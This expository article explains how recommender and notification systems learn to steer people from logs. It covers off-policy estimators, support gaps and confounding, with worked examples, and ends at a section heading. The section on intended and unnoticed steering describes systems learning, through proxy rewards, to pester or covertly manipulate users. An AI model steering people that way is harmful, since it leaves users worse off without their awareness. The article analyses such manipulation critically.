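# Learning to steer people from logged interaction data

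## What is being learned when a system learns to steer people from logs?

Recommender systems, advertising systems and chatbots log what they do and how people respond, such as which video a site showed and how long the viewer stayed, or which ad ran and who clicked on it. A company can use these logs to estimate how people respond to what its system does, and then have the system do whatever brings the response the company rewards. The methods come from statistics, particularly the study of cause and effect, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to maximize its reward. An *intervention* is anything a system does that may change what a person does next. *Steering* means choosing interventions so that people behave in the way that earns the system reward. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and also covers systems that remind people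 to take their pills.

Push notifications are a simple example because the app only has to decide whether to interrupt someone now. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter (now X) made this decision. The system periodically picked the most promising tweet for each user and either sent a notification about it or didn't. The *situation* is what the system has on record at that moment: who the user is, which tweet it picked, and how the user treated earlier notifications. The intervention is to send or not to send. The *response* is whether the user opens the notification or ignores it. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, here 1 for an open and 0 for anything else.

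A *log* is a long list of such episodes. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has published one that covers 200 million practice reminders over 35 days. For each reminder, it lists which message template Duolingo sent and whether the learner responded within two hours.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each intervention in each situation. Learning from logs always involves two policies. The *logging policy* was in use when the data was recorded, and the *target policy* is the new one whose effect somebody wants to estimate or improve. Duolingo's old policy picked reminders at random from a pool. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, engineers then set out to build a system that would find the best reminder for each user each day. Twitter's logging policy mostly sent everything, up to a daily limit.

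### From one reminder to a sequence

For a single decision, the objective is the expected reward of the policy:

V(π) = E[ r(x, a) ]

Here x is a situation the app encounters, a is the intervention that the policy π picks in that situation, r is the reward that follows, and E is the average over all of these. O'Brien and colleagues point out that, for notifications, the best one-step policy under this formula is to send everything. Nobody can open a notification that never arrives, so sending always has the higher expected reward, even when the tweet is dull.

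The user is still there tomorrow, though. Somebody who gets a run of dull notifications may stop looking at them or switch them off, and a one-step objective has no place for that. The objective for a sequence does:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, and it sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only an immediate open counts, and the result is again the send-everything policy. At γ = 0.95, an open ten notifications from now counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

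Today's intervention changes the person who gets tomorrow's, so the system's decisions can't be treated as separate. Researchers usually model this dependence as a *Markov decision process*, which has states (the facts that affect what happens next), actions (the interventions), rewards, and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action). "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, so older history adds nothing to the forecast. In an app that acts on people, the transition probabilities describe how people change, and learning to steer is mostly learning these probabilities. Real people fit the model imperfectly because their plans matter and logs don't record them. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) therefore adds a hidden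 variable for the other person's current strategy.

Twitter used a crude version in which the changing part of the state was a *streak*, the number of notifications in a row that the user had opened (positive) or ignored (negative). Three opens give a streak of 3, and one ignored notification after that resets it to −1. In the logs, users on a positive streak opened more than their own average, and users on a negative streak opened less. The team interpreted this as users learning to trust notifications after good ones and to ignore them after dull ones. But somebody who opens notifications only at weekends also produces streaks, so the team could not tell from the logs how much of the pattern was causal. They guessed several values for the causal fraction and tried each of them on users.

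The system can use a model like this to score its options. A *Q-value* is the total discounted reward the system can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. For example, suppose γ is 0.95, and a user's future opens are worth 3.0 as things stand, 3.2 after an opened notification and 2.8 after an ignored one.

- Keeping quiet has a Q-value of 0.95 × 3.0 = 2.85.
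- Sending a tweet with a 10% chance of an open has a Q-value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 × 3.2) + 0.9 × (0.95 × 2.8), or about 2.80. The app should keep quiet.
- Sending a tweet with a 20% chance of an open comes to about 2.94, so the app should send it.

*Horizon* (2018), a paper on Facebook's reinforcement-learning platform, describes the same comparison. The system sends a notification when Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. This rule replaced a filter that combined several predictions into a score but didn't capture the incremental value of sending.

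### Predicting behavior and predicting response

The word "incremental" matters because predicting who will return sounds much like predicting who will return because of the reminder. A system that predicts the first instead of the second can do worse than chance.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) shows this with real reminders. In 2017 the City University of New York and the design firm ideas42 randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to get extra texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid. Filing by the deadline rose from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should remind if it could remind only half of them.

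Write Y(1) for whether a student files with the reminder and Y(0) for whether the same student files without it. The effect of the reminder on students with characteristics x is the average difference:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Nobody ever sees both outcomes for one student. Random assignment gets around this, because it makes reminded and unreminded students with similar characteristics comparable. If π(x) is 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the rest, a little rearranging gives the expected filing rate under the policy:

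E[ Y(0) ] + E[ π(X) τ(X) ]

The policy does not affect the first term, so the choice of whom to remind depends only on τ. Even a perfect forecast of who will file without a reminder does not, on its own, help with that choice.

A common practice is to help those who seem most at risk, here the half of students least likely to file. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding this half would have raised filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everybody. Reminding a random half would have achieved about half of the full gain, and choosing students by a direct estimate of τ achieved 68% of it. Targeting the students least likely to file probably does worst because a text message is a weak push, which moves students who are already close to filing but does little for those who are far from it. With a stronger intervention, the ranking of these methods might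 well be different.

Predictions of behavior can still be useful. The best rule in the study used a simple formula to estimate the reminder's effect from each student's predicted chance of filing, and achieved around 75% of the full gain. It worked because these predictions weren't noisy, unlike direct estimates of τ. But it still needed the experiment to relate the predicted chance of filing to the reminder's effect.

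*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that makes the same separation at a much larger scale. It decides whether and when to send push notifications to users of Douyin, ByteDance's video app with over a billion users. If a habitually active user still hasn't opened the app by evening, the system becomes more likely to send a push. For someone who rarely opens the app, it becomes less likely to send one, since a push at that hour probably won't change anything.

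### Why use logs at all?

The direct way to measure response is an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two or more versions of a system and compares the results. In Douyin's 14-day test, the new system raised the number of days users were active by 0.28% compared with the previous system, and reduced by 1.9% the number of people who revoked permission for notifications.

Differences this small take many users and a long time to detect. Twitter ran its test for 33 days because a policy can look good for a week and then wear people out. Before that, the company had set its sending thresholds through a series of A/B tests, which took so much manual effort that the team rarely repeated them. A bad version can also harm the people who receive it. O'Brien and colleagues give the risk of a poor user experience as one reason for not testing every combination of settings, and Hong and colleagues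 call online experimentation with humans potentially unsafe.

Logs, by contrast, already exist. Zhang and colleagues trained on more than six months of them. Learning a policy for a sequence of decisions from stored records alone, without trying anything new on people, is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wrote a much-used tutorial on it, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. However, the records reflect what the logging policy did. Twitter's had no entries for moments when the system sent nothing. Statistical estimators can reweight old records to imitate a new policy, but hidden causes can bias the estimates, and a model's predictions about untried interventions may be badly wrong. Both Twitter and Douyin therefore learned from logs first and then ran an A/B test on the result.

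### Intended steering, unnoticed steering and manipulation

The college that sent the reminders wanted students to file, and said so in the messages. Hong and colleagues set out to train an agent to move its human partner in a cooking game toward more useful tasks. In cases like these, the designers intended the steering and could name the behavior they wanted.

A system can also learn to steer people because of its reward, without anybody noticing. Designers choose a number to stand in for what they care about, and training reinforces whatever raises it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that opening a notification doesn't guarantee that the user got any value from it. An opened notification scores 1 whether it informed the user or merely alarmed them. At Douyin, annoyance counts against a push notification only when it leads people to turn notifications off.

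Twitter's results suggest that the choice of reward matters a great deal. Compared with the existing hand-tuned filter, the best learned policy sent 5.8% fewer notifications, users opened 8% more of those they got, and the number of daily active users rose by 0.2%. O'Brien and colleagues present this as an improvement on every measure, which it is relative to that filter. But the send-everything policy, which they ran alongside it, raised daily active users by 0.4% to 0.5%, while the share of notifications that people opened fell by 12% to 16%. If the company had rewarded only daily users over a month, training would probably have produced a system that pesters people, without anyone deciding that it should.

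*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the question of whether this is manipulation into four considerations, chosen with unplanned behavior in mind.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. To check, researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the person. Twitter's notifications have such a path, because a notification can affect the user's trust and so whether they open later ones. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behavior, because training may never find the behavior that the incentive favors, and a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

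Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behavior affects its objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. One proposed test is whether the system had alternatives and its action was at least as good as any of them by its own model of the world. Another is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behavior adapts. The first test is hard to run on many systems because they have no model of the world that anyone can read. Twitter's scheduler seems to pass it easily, since the team computed its thresholds from an explicit model of future opens, but few people would call the scheduler a manipulator.

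**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are easy to notice, yet people commonly call them manipulative, and reminder apps are prone to nagging. It is also unclear what the person has to be unaware of. For example, a Twitter user sees the notification but not the streak calculation behind it.

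Deciding whether a system harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and somebody has to choose that baseline. It could be a competitor's app, a chronological feed, or no app at all. People also change without any system's influence, often for the better. But if the definition of manipulation leaves out harm, a tutoring program that orders math exercises to change what students believe would count as manipulative.

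Later definitions disagree about which of these to require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes covertness, describing manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, and counts that as a harm in itself, even when the attempt fails or the outcome is fine. By contrast, the European Union's ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, but it does not require human intent. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training, except where the behavior is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

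One workable definition limits "manipulation" to steering that meets four conditions: training rewards it, the system does it systematically, the person can't readily see how it works, and the person ends up worse off. When a case meets only some of these conditions, naming them is more informative than calling it manipulation. This definition excludes open nagging, which is a real drawback.

It also leaves some cases unresolved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which an AI agent nudges somebody to stand up. The nudge may well serve that person if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if the main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. Systems built for these two purposes could leave identical logs of the vital signs, the nudge and the person standing up. To tell them apart, an investigator would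 need to know what reward each system was optimizing and who had set it.

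## How can old logs show what a new policy would do?

Suppose an app has shown ad A to most users and ad B to a few, and the company wants to know how many people would click if everyone saw B. The company can't get this number directly from the log, which records only how each user responded to the ad they saw. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the reward of a target policy from records that a different policy produced. For a single decision, analysts can predict the missing responses, reweight the responses they have, or combine the two methods.

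### Predicting the missing responses

Write the log as n records, each with a situation xᵢ, an intervention aᵢ and a reward rᵢ. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the logging policy chooses a in situation x, and π(a | x) the same for the target policy. The obvious approach is to fit a *response model* r̂(x, a), which predicts the reward from the situation and the intervention. The analyst then goes back through the logged situations, works out what the target policy would do in each, and averages the predictions:

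V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

This is the *direct method*. Its estimate is correct if r̂ is right, on average, about the interventions that the target policy chooses. But fitting makes r̂ most accurate where the log has the most records, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that those cases may not be the ones that matter for the new policy. If the old system showed cooking videos to people who cook, the log contains little about how they respond to chess videos, so the estimate for a policy that shows them chess videos depends on the model's least accurate predictions. The size of the error is also hard to estimate from the data, which is why *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes such estimates as hard to trust.

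### Reweighting the responses in the log

*Inverse propensity weighting* needs no predictions of behavior. Take the target policy's expected reward in one situation, then multiply and divide each term by μ:

Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) = Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · r(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's own choices, and the log is a sample of exactly those. So the estimate is a weighted average of the recorded rewards:

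V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The denominator is the *propensity*, the probability that the logging policy would make the choice it made. Choices that were rare under the logging policy but are common under the new one get large weights.

Say the log covers 1,000 users, and the app showed each of them A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Of the 900 who saw A, 90 clicked, and of the 100 who saw B, 20 clicked. For the policy "always B", every A record has weight 0 and every B record has weight 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated click rate is 20 × 10 / 1,000, or 20%.

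The plain click rate among people who saw B is also 20%, because the app chose between the ads regardless of who the user was. Weighting makes a difference when the old policy's choice depended on the user. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are regulars and half are newcomers, and the app showed B to half of the regulars but only a tenth of the newcomers. Of the 250 regulars who saw B, 75 clicked, and of the 50 newcomers, 5 did. The plain click rate for B is 80 out of 300, about 27%, which is too high because regulars click more often and made up most of the people who saw B. Weighting the regulars' clicks by 2 and the newcomers' by 10 gives (75 × 2 + 5 × 10) / 1,000 = 20%, the correct rate for the whole population.

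The disadvantage is that the estimate is noisy, because in the first log it depends on 20 clicks that each count ten times. Each user contributes 10 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so the variance per user is 100 × 0.02 − 0.2² = 1.96, and the standard error is √(1.96 / 1,000), about 4.4 percentage points. If the app had shown B to all 1,000 users, the standard error would have been 1.3 points. The log would need about twelve times as many users to give an equally precise estimate.

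Weighting requires correct propensities. If the company believed it had shown B with probability 0.2, each click would count 5 times and the estimate would be 10%, half the true figure. The logging policy must also have had some chance of choosing anything the target policy would choose. Interpreting the result causally takes further assumptions, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The main one is that nothing missing from the log affected both which ad people saw and whether they clicked.

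### Combining the two

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the response model's answer and uses the weights to correct it:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the direct method. The second takes the model's errors on the logged choices and reweights them. Suppose the model predicts that 12% of people will click on B. That would be 12 clicks from the 100 people who saw B, but the log contains 20. The correction is 10 × (20 − 12) / 1,000, or 8 points, which raises the estimate from 12% to 20%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 20% but the company uses the wrong propensity, 0.2. The model's errors sum to zero, so the wrong weight has no effect and the estimate is again 20%.

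If the model and the weights are both wrong, the estimate is 12% + 5 × 8 / 1,000 = 16%. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the product of the two errors. Here the model is 8 points too low and the weights are half what they should be, so the estimate is 4 points too low. If the predictions and the propensities are each off by 10%, the bias is about 1%.

A good response model also reduces the noise, but sometimes only slightly. In the example, even a perfect model lowers the standard error only from 4.4 points to 4.0, because whether a particular person clicks is still largely chance.

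In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) checked all three methods against live advertising traffic at Meta. Meta's logs contain no usable propensities, because auctions, audience targeting and business rules change which ad a person sees after the ranking model runs. The team therefore trained a classifier to tell which policy an ad impression came from, and used the ratio of its probabilities as the weight. Six policies had each served a separate share of users in an A/B test, so their true click rates were known. The response models' estimates of these rates were off by 12% to 14% on average, the weighting estimates by about 4%, and the doubly robust estimates by about 2%.

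Picking the best of the five candidate policies was harder. A random guess is right 20% of the time. Weighting picked the best policy in 24% of 50 random subsamples, and the better doubly robust estimator did so in 44%. The plain response model was right in 36% despite having the largest errors, probably because its errors were similar for every candidate and mostly canceled out in the ranking. The best candidates were nearly tied, and Malmir and colleagues concluded that this set should go to an A/B test.

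### Clipping

One rare event can dominate a weighted average. If one of the 1,000 users saw an ad that the logging policy had a 0.001 chance of showing and the target policy always shows, that user's record has a weight of 1,000. A single click from that user then adds 100 percentage points to the estimate. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 20, the same click adds 2 points.

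Clipping biases the estimate. In the example with ads A and B, a cap of 5 halves the standard error to 2.2 points, but it also halves the estimate to 10%. More data would make the company more confident in the wrong number. When rewards are never negative, clipping always lowers estimates, and it tends to lower them most for policies that differ most from the old one. A company that compares clipped estimates therefore favors its existing system.

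Clipping does less harm in the doubly robust formula, because the response model makes up for some of the weight that the cap removes. The cap may also not need precise tuning. In simulations by Malmir and colleagues, caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same error, while a cap of 1 lost most of the benefit of weighting when the old and new policies differed a lot.

### Why long sequences are harder

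When a system makes many decisions about the same person, the analyst has to reweight the whole sequence. For H decisions, that means multiplying the ratios:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H)]

The probabilities of the person's reactions are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the method still needs no model of the person. But the weights multiply across steps. If the old policy makes the new policy's choice one time in ten, each matching step has a weight of 10, and a sequence of ten matching steps has a weight of ten billion. Only one sequence in ten billion will match at all ten steps, so a log of a million users will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero. If it does contain one, the estimate will be 10,000 times that user's reward.

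Policies that differ only slightly have the same problem, but after more steps. If the ratio is 1.2 at every step, the product is about 6 after ten steps and about 80 million after a hundred.

One improvement is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't have affected it. This adds no bias, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that it doesn't always reduce the variance. Another is to divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of records, which introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows.

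Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences by applying the correction at every step, starting from the last. This requires a model of Q-values. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct. But even with a perfect model, it can have high variance when outcomes are unpredictable, as people's reactions usually are.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product. They compare how often people would be in each state over the long run under each policy, and weight the logged data by the ratio of those frequencies. The analyst has to estimate this ratio from the log, and the recorded state has to capture everything relevant about the person.

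### YouTube's recommender

A cruder solution is to keep one ratio and drop the rest. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that did this. It picked candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model then ranked them along with candidates from other systems. The reward for a video depended on what the user did with it and was zero if they didn't click. The system added up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.

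The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On raw logs, this also favors whatever the old policy did often. In a simple problem with a fixed reward for each video, training ends with

π(a) ∝ r(a) μ(a)

so a mediocre video that the old system showed constantly can beat an excellent one that it rarely showed. Chen and colleagues simulated ten videos worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that favored the worst of them. By this formula, the best video ends up with under 5% of the recommendations, the same share as the worst. With weighting, training converged on always recommending the best one.

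YouTube had no recorded propensities to build the weights from. The logs came from several recommenders, many outside the team's control, and some of those didn't randomize. The team therefore added a second output to its neural network and trained it to predict which video the old mix of systems would show a user in a given state. If one system always picks video 1 for users in that state and another always picks video 2, the estimate treats the choice as random. This is reasonable only if whatever determined the choice affected the user's response only through the video shown.

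The exact weight for a recommendation also includes a ratio for every later recommendation, and another for how likely each policy is to bring the user to that state. The team kept only π(a | s) / μ(a | s) for the current recommendation, so a video gets credit for what happened when the old systems chose the videos after it. The approximation is good as long as the new policy stays close to the old ones, but it could easily miss a strategy that works only if the new policy follows it for several steps.

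YouTube also shows many videos at once, and a policy that is best for a single slot tends to put nearly all its probability on one video. If the system draws K times from π, the chance that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Optimizing this instead of π multiplies each training update by

K (1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, about 3.3 for one it picks 10% of the time, and under 0.1 for one it picks 30% of the time. Once a good video is likely to appear on the page, training mostly stops raising its probability, so other videos can gain. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that a user engages with at most one video per page.

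The team then ran a series of live tests. Adding the one-step correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old system's favorites. It had no statistically significant effect on watch time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying the site more, but a count of views can't establish that. Adding the top-K multiplier, with K = 16 and weights capped at e³ (about 20), raised watch time by 0.85%. In a later test, raising the cap to e⁵ (about 148) lowered watch time by 0.52%, so some bias from capping was worth accepting at YouTube. Each test started from the system produced by the previous one, so the gains can't simply be added up.

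### A longer correction in 2026

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) restored some of the missing ratios in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. The team, from AI VK and HSE University in Moscow, used Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion user interactions with music tracks. They treated each unbroken run of recommended tracks as one session. A like earned 1 point, and listening earned up to 0.1 more, depending on how much of the track the person heard. The weight for each recommendation is the product of up to ten ratios, for the current track and the ones after it.

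The team capped this product at 0.5, which is surprisingly low. A weight of 1 means the two policies are equally likely to produce a sequence. With a cap below that, the correction can reduce the influence of sequences the new policy has become unlikely to produce, but it can't give extra influence to the ones the new policy favors. The cap probably provides most of the protection against exploding weights.

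To evaluate the policy, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a listener would like each track and how much of it they would hear. Real sessions in the test data had an average reward of 0.59. For the new policy, the response model gave an estimate of 0.54, weighting gave 1.47 and the doubly robust estimator gave 0.63. Errors in the estimated logging policy are a more likely cause of the gap between the weighted figure and the real one than clipping. Matveev and colleagues attribute the gap to both, but clipping can only lower the estimate because these rewards are never negative.

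All three estimators ranked the new policy above two conventionally trained recommenders. The doubly robust estimate put it 2% above the better of them, with about 0.9% coming from the use of ten ratios instead of one. The researchers did not test the policy live, which they call the main limitation of their study. A 2% advantage is weak evidence that listeners would respond better to the new policy, because the estimates for the same policy differ by more than a factor of two.

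### Interventions that nobody tried

Suppose the app from the first example also has an ad C that it has never shown. Every record in the log has zero weight under the policy "always C", so the weighted estimate is 0%, with a calculated standard error of zero. This estimate contains no information about C, even though the zero standard error makes it look very precise.

The *support condition* rules this out by requiring μ(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0. In each situation, the logging policy must have had some chance of making every choice that the target policy might make. Showing B to a million adults provides no support for showing it to children. Twitter's logs covered only the notifications it sent, so no weighting of them could have revealed the effect of not sending a notification.

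Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that if the logging policy never tries some interventions the new policy would use, the estimate leaves out exactly the reward those interventions would have earned. Neither clipping nor any amount of data from the same logging policy fixes this.

If untried interventions are left out of a policy's score, they count as 0, so whether they look good or bad depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If a click is worth 1 and no click 0, untried ads look useless and training avoids them. If rewards run from −1 to 0, as they might when a company counts complaints, untried ads get the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues compare a good policy worth −0.1 with a bad one worth −0.7 that chooses untried interventions 60% of the time. If each of those would really have earned −1, leaving them out raises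 the bad policy's score by 0.6, to −0.1. Training may then select the bad policy because it scores as well as the good one.

The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve the problem either. The logs contain no responses to C that could correct the response model, so the estimate is just that model's prediction from data on other ads.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways of coping: forbid untried interventions, fill in their rewards with predictions, or consider only policies that rarely choose them. They found the last particularly effective. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, take a related approach that needs no propensity weights. Their method aims for a policy of the form

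π(a | x) ∝ μ(a | x) exp( r(x, a) / β )

where a large β keeps the new policy close to the old one and a small β lets it move further toward high rewards. They argue that this suits recommenders, because the existing policy is usually decent and companies retrain often. Anything with μ = 0 stays at zero, however high its reward would have been.

To find out how people respond to C, somebody has to show it to them. YouTube considered fully random recommendations too risky, since they would probably include inappropriate videos. Instead, it gave 5% of users recommendations drawn at random from the videos the model scored highest for them, with higher-scoring videos more likely to be picked. Training on the resulting data raised watch time by 0.07%. This system still couldn't recommend any other videos to those users, so its logs couldn't show how they would have responded to those videos.

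## How do hidden causes in the logs mislead?

Logs can mislead even about interventions that the old system used thousands of times. A *confounder* is something that affected both which intervention a person received and how they behaved. Analysts can correct for a confounder that the log records, but a hidden confounder can make a helpful intervention look harmful or a useless intervention look effective.

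Suppose an app sends most of its reminders to people who have been drifting away:

| | Reminded | Of those, returned | Not reminded | Of those, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 600 (75%) |
| Lapsing users | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 640 (64%) |

If the app chose whom to remind at random within each type, then reminders raise the return rate by 5 points among regular users and by 10 points among lapsing users. But in the bottom row, people who got a reminder returned far less often than people who didn't, because most of the reminded people were lapsing users, who seldom return whatever the app does. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

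If the log records each user's type, inverse propensity weighting fixes the problem. The app reminded regular users with probability 0.2 and lapsing users with probability 0.8, so a reminded regular user counts 5 times and a reminded lapsing user 1.25 times. The estimated return rate if the app reminded everyone is (160 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 55%. The estimated rate if it reminded no one is (600 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 2,000 = 47.5%. Reminders therefore raise the return rate by 7.5 percentage points on average.

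Without the user type, the log describes 2,000 people who look alike, half of whom got a reminder. The estimated propensity is 0.5 for everyone, so every weight is 2 and the weighted estimates are again 40% and 64%. The doubly robust estimator gives the same answer because a response model that predicts 40% and 64% fits these records perfectly, leaving no errors to correct.

A better weighting cannot help, because a very different world would produce the same log. In that world, all 2,000 people are of a single type, the app flips a coin to decide whom to remind, and the reminder irritates people enough to cut the return rate from 64% to 40%. The app should stop sending reminders there, but in the first world it should send them to everybody. Any formula that uses only the log gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

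The assumption that there are no hidden confounders is called *unconfoundedness*. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call it fundamentally unverifiable and give a medical example of what can happen when it fails. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, with one showing 40–50% fewer cases. Doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. In a randomized trial, the women on hormones had more heart disease, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

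The hidden cause can also be as ordinary as a person's plans for the evening. In chatbot logs, for instance, a heart reaction may just mark the end of a chat the user was already leaving.

### Checking log-based estimates against experiments

Researchers can test how much hidden causes mislead in practice by setting aside the control group of a randomized experiment and trying to recover the experiment's result from the remaining records. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* for 15 advertising campaigns that ran on Facebook in 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users.

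In these experiments, Facebook randomly put each targeted user in a test group or a control group. When the ad would have won an auction to be shown to a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead. Some people in the test group didn't see the ad either, because they didn't log in or another advertiser won the auction. The log-based methods compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't, which is the only comparison an advertiser can make without a control group.

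This comparison has obvious confounders. People who spend more time on Facebook tend to be more active online, so they are more likely both to see an ad and to buy things. The delivery system also targets people it predicts will buy. Gordon and colleagues tried to correct for these differences using methods including matching, weighting and regression, and progressively richer data on each user.

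*Lift* is the percentage by which an ad raises purchases among the people who see it. In one retailer's campaign, 0.079% of those people bought something, and the experiment implied that 0.046% would have done so without the ad, a lift of 73%. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't gave a lift of 316%, and matching the two groups on age and gender gave 222%. With the richest data, most methods gave between 74% and 100%, a fairly good match for the experiment's 73%.

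The estimates for other campaigns were much further off. In one, the experiment found a lift of 2.4%, and the lowest log-based estimate was 1,306%. The ad had reached under 7% of the test group, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that this let the delivery system be very selective in picking likely buyers. In another campaign the true lift was also 2.4%, but almost all the methods gave estimates of a 6% to 14% drop in purchases. Overestimates were more common. In half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three.

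The usual diagnostic check did not reveal this, because after matching, the people who saw the ad and the people who didn't had nearly the same averages on the recorded variables. Gordon and colleagues then calculated how strong a hidden variable would have to be to account for the remaining error. For the retailer, a weak variable would be enough, one about as informative as census data on the user's neighborhood. For the campaign with the 1,306% estimate, the hidden variable would need five to ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded variables together.

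*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether more data and better models would close the gap, using 563 Facebook experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. Some experiments had several test groups or measured several outcomes, so there were 1,673 results to recover. The team trained neural networks on over 5,000 variables per user.

They compared two methods. Propensity score matching groups users by their estimated probability of seeing the ad and compares outcomes within each group. Double machine learning combines those probabilities with a response model, much as the doubly robust estimator does. These are the median lifts:

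| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and similar | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a cart and similar | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases, sign-ups and similar | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was the better method, but about 75% of its estimates still differed significantly from the experimental result. In roughly one case in five, its error was larger than with no correction.

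An advertiser can't correct these estimates by dividing them by three or four, because the errors go in both directions. For the purchases and sign-ups where the experiments found a lift of around 4%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −62% to +41%.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies in the data more than in the models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on an auction held at that moment, and platforms typically don't keep the details. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, so storing them all would be very expensive. Software used these data to choose who saw the ads, but they were hidden causes for anyone who analyzed the logs later.

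Estimates were somewhat more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. The study covers only large campaigns by US advertisers who chose to run an experiment, so the errors elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

Malmir and colleagues got results that look much better than these, but on an easier problem. Their doubly robust estimates of click rates at Meta were off by only about 2%. They were estimating the overall click rate under each policy, and an A/B test had decided which policy served which users. The effect of an ad on purchases is a small difference between two rates, so even a modest bias in one of them can be larger than the effect itself.

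Hidden causes can also inflate the estimated returns from search ads. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay that randomized across geographic markets instead of individual users. The returns from search advertising were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated, and ads that appeared when people searched for brand names had no measurable short-term benefit. Somebody who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably going to the site anyway. The intention to buy, which the log doesn't record, leads to both the click on the ad and the purchase.

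### Choosing whom to steer

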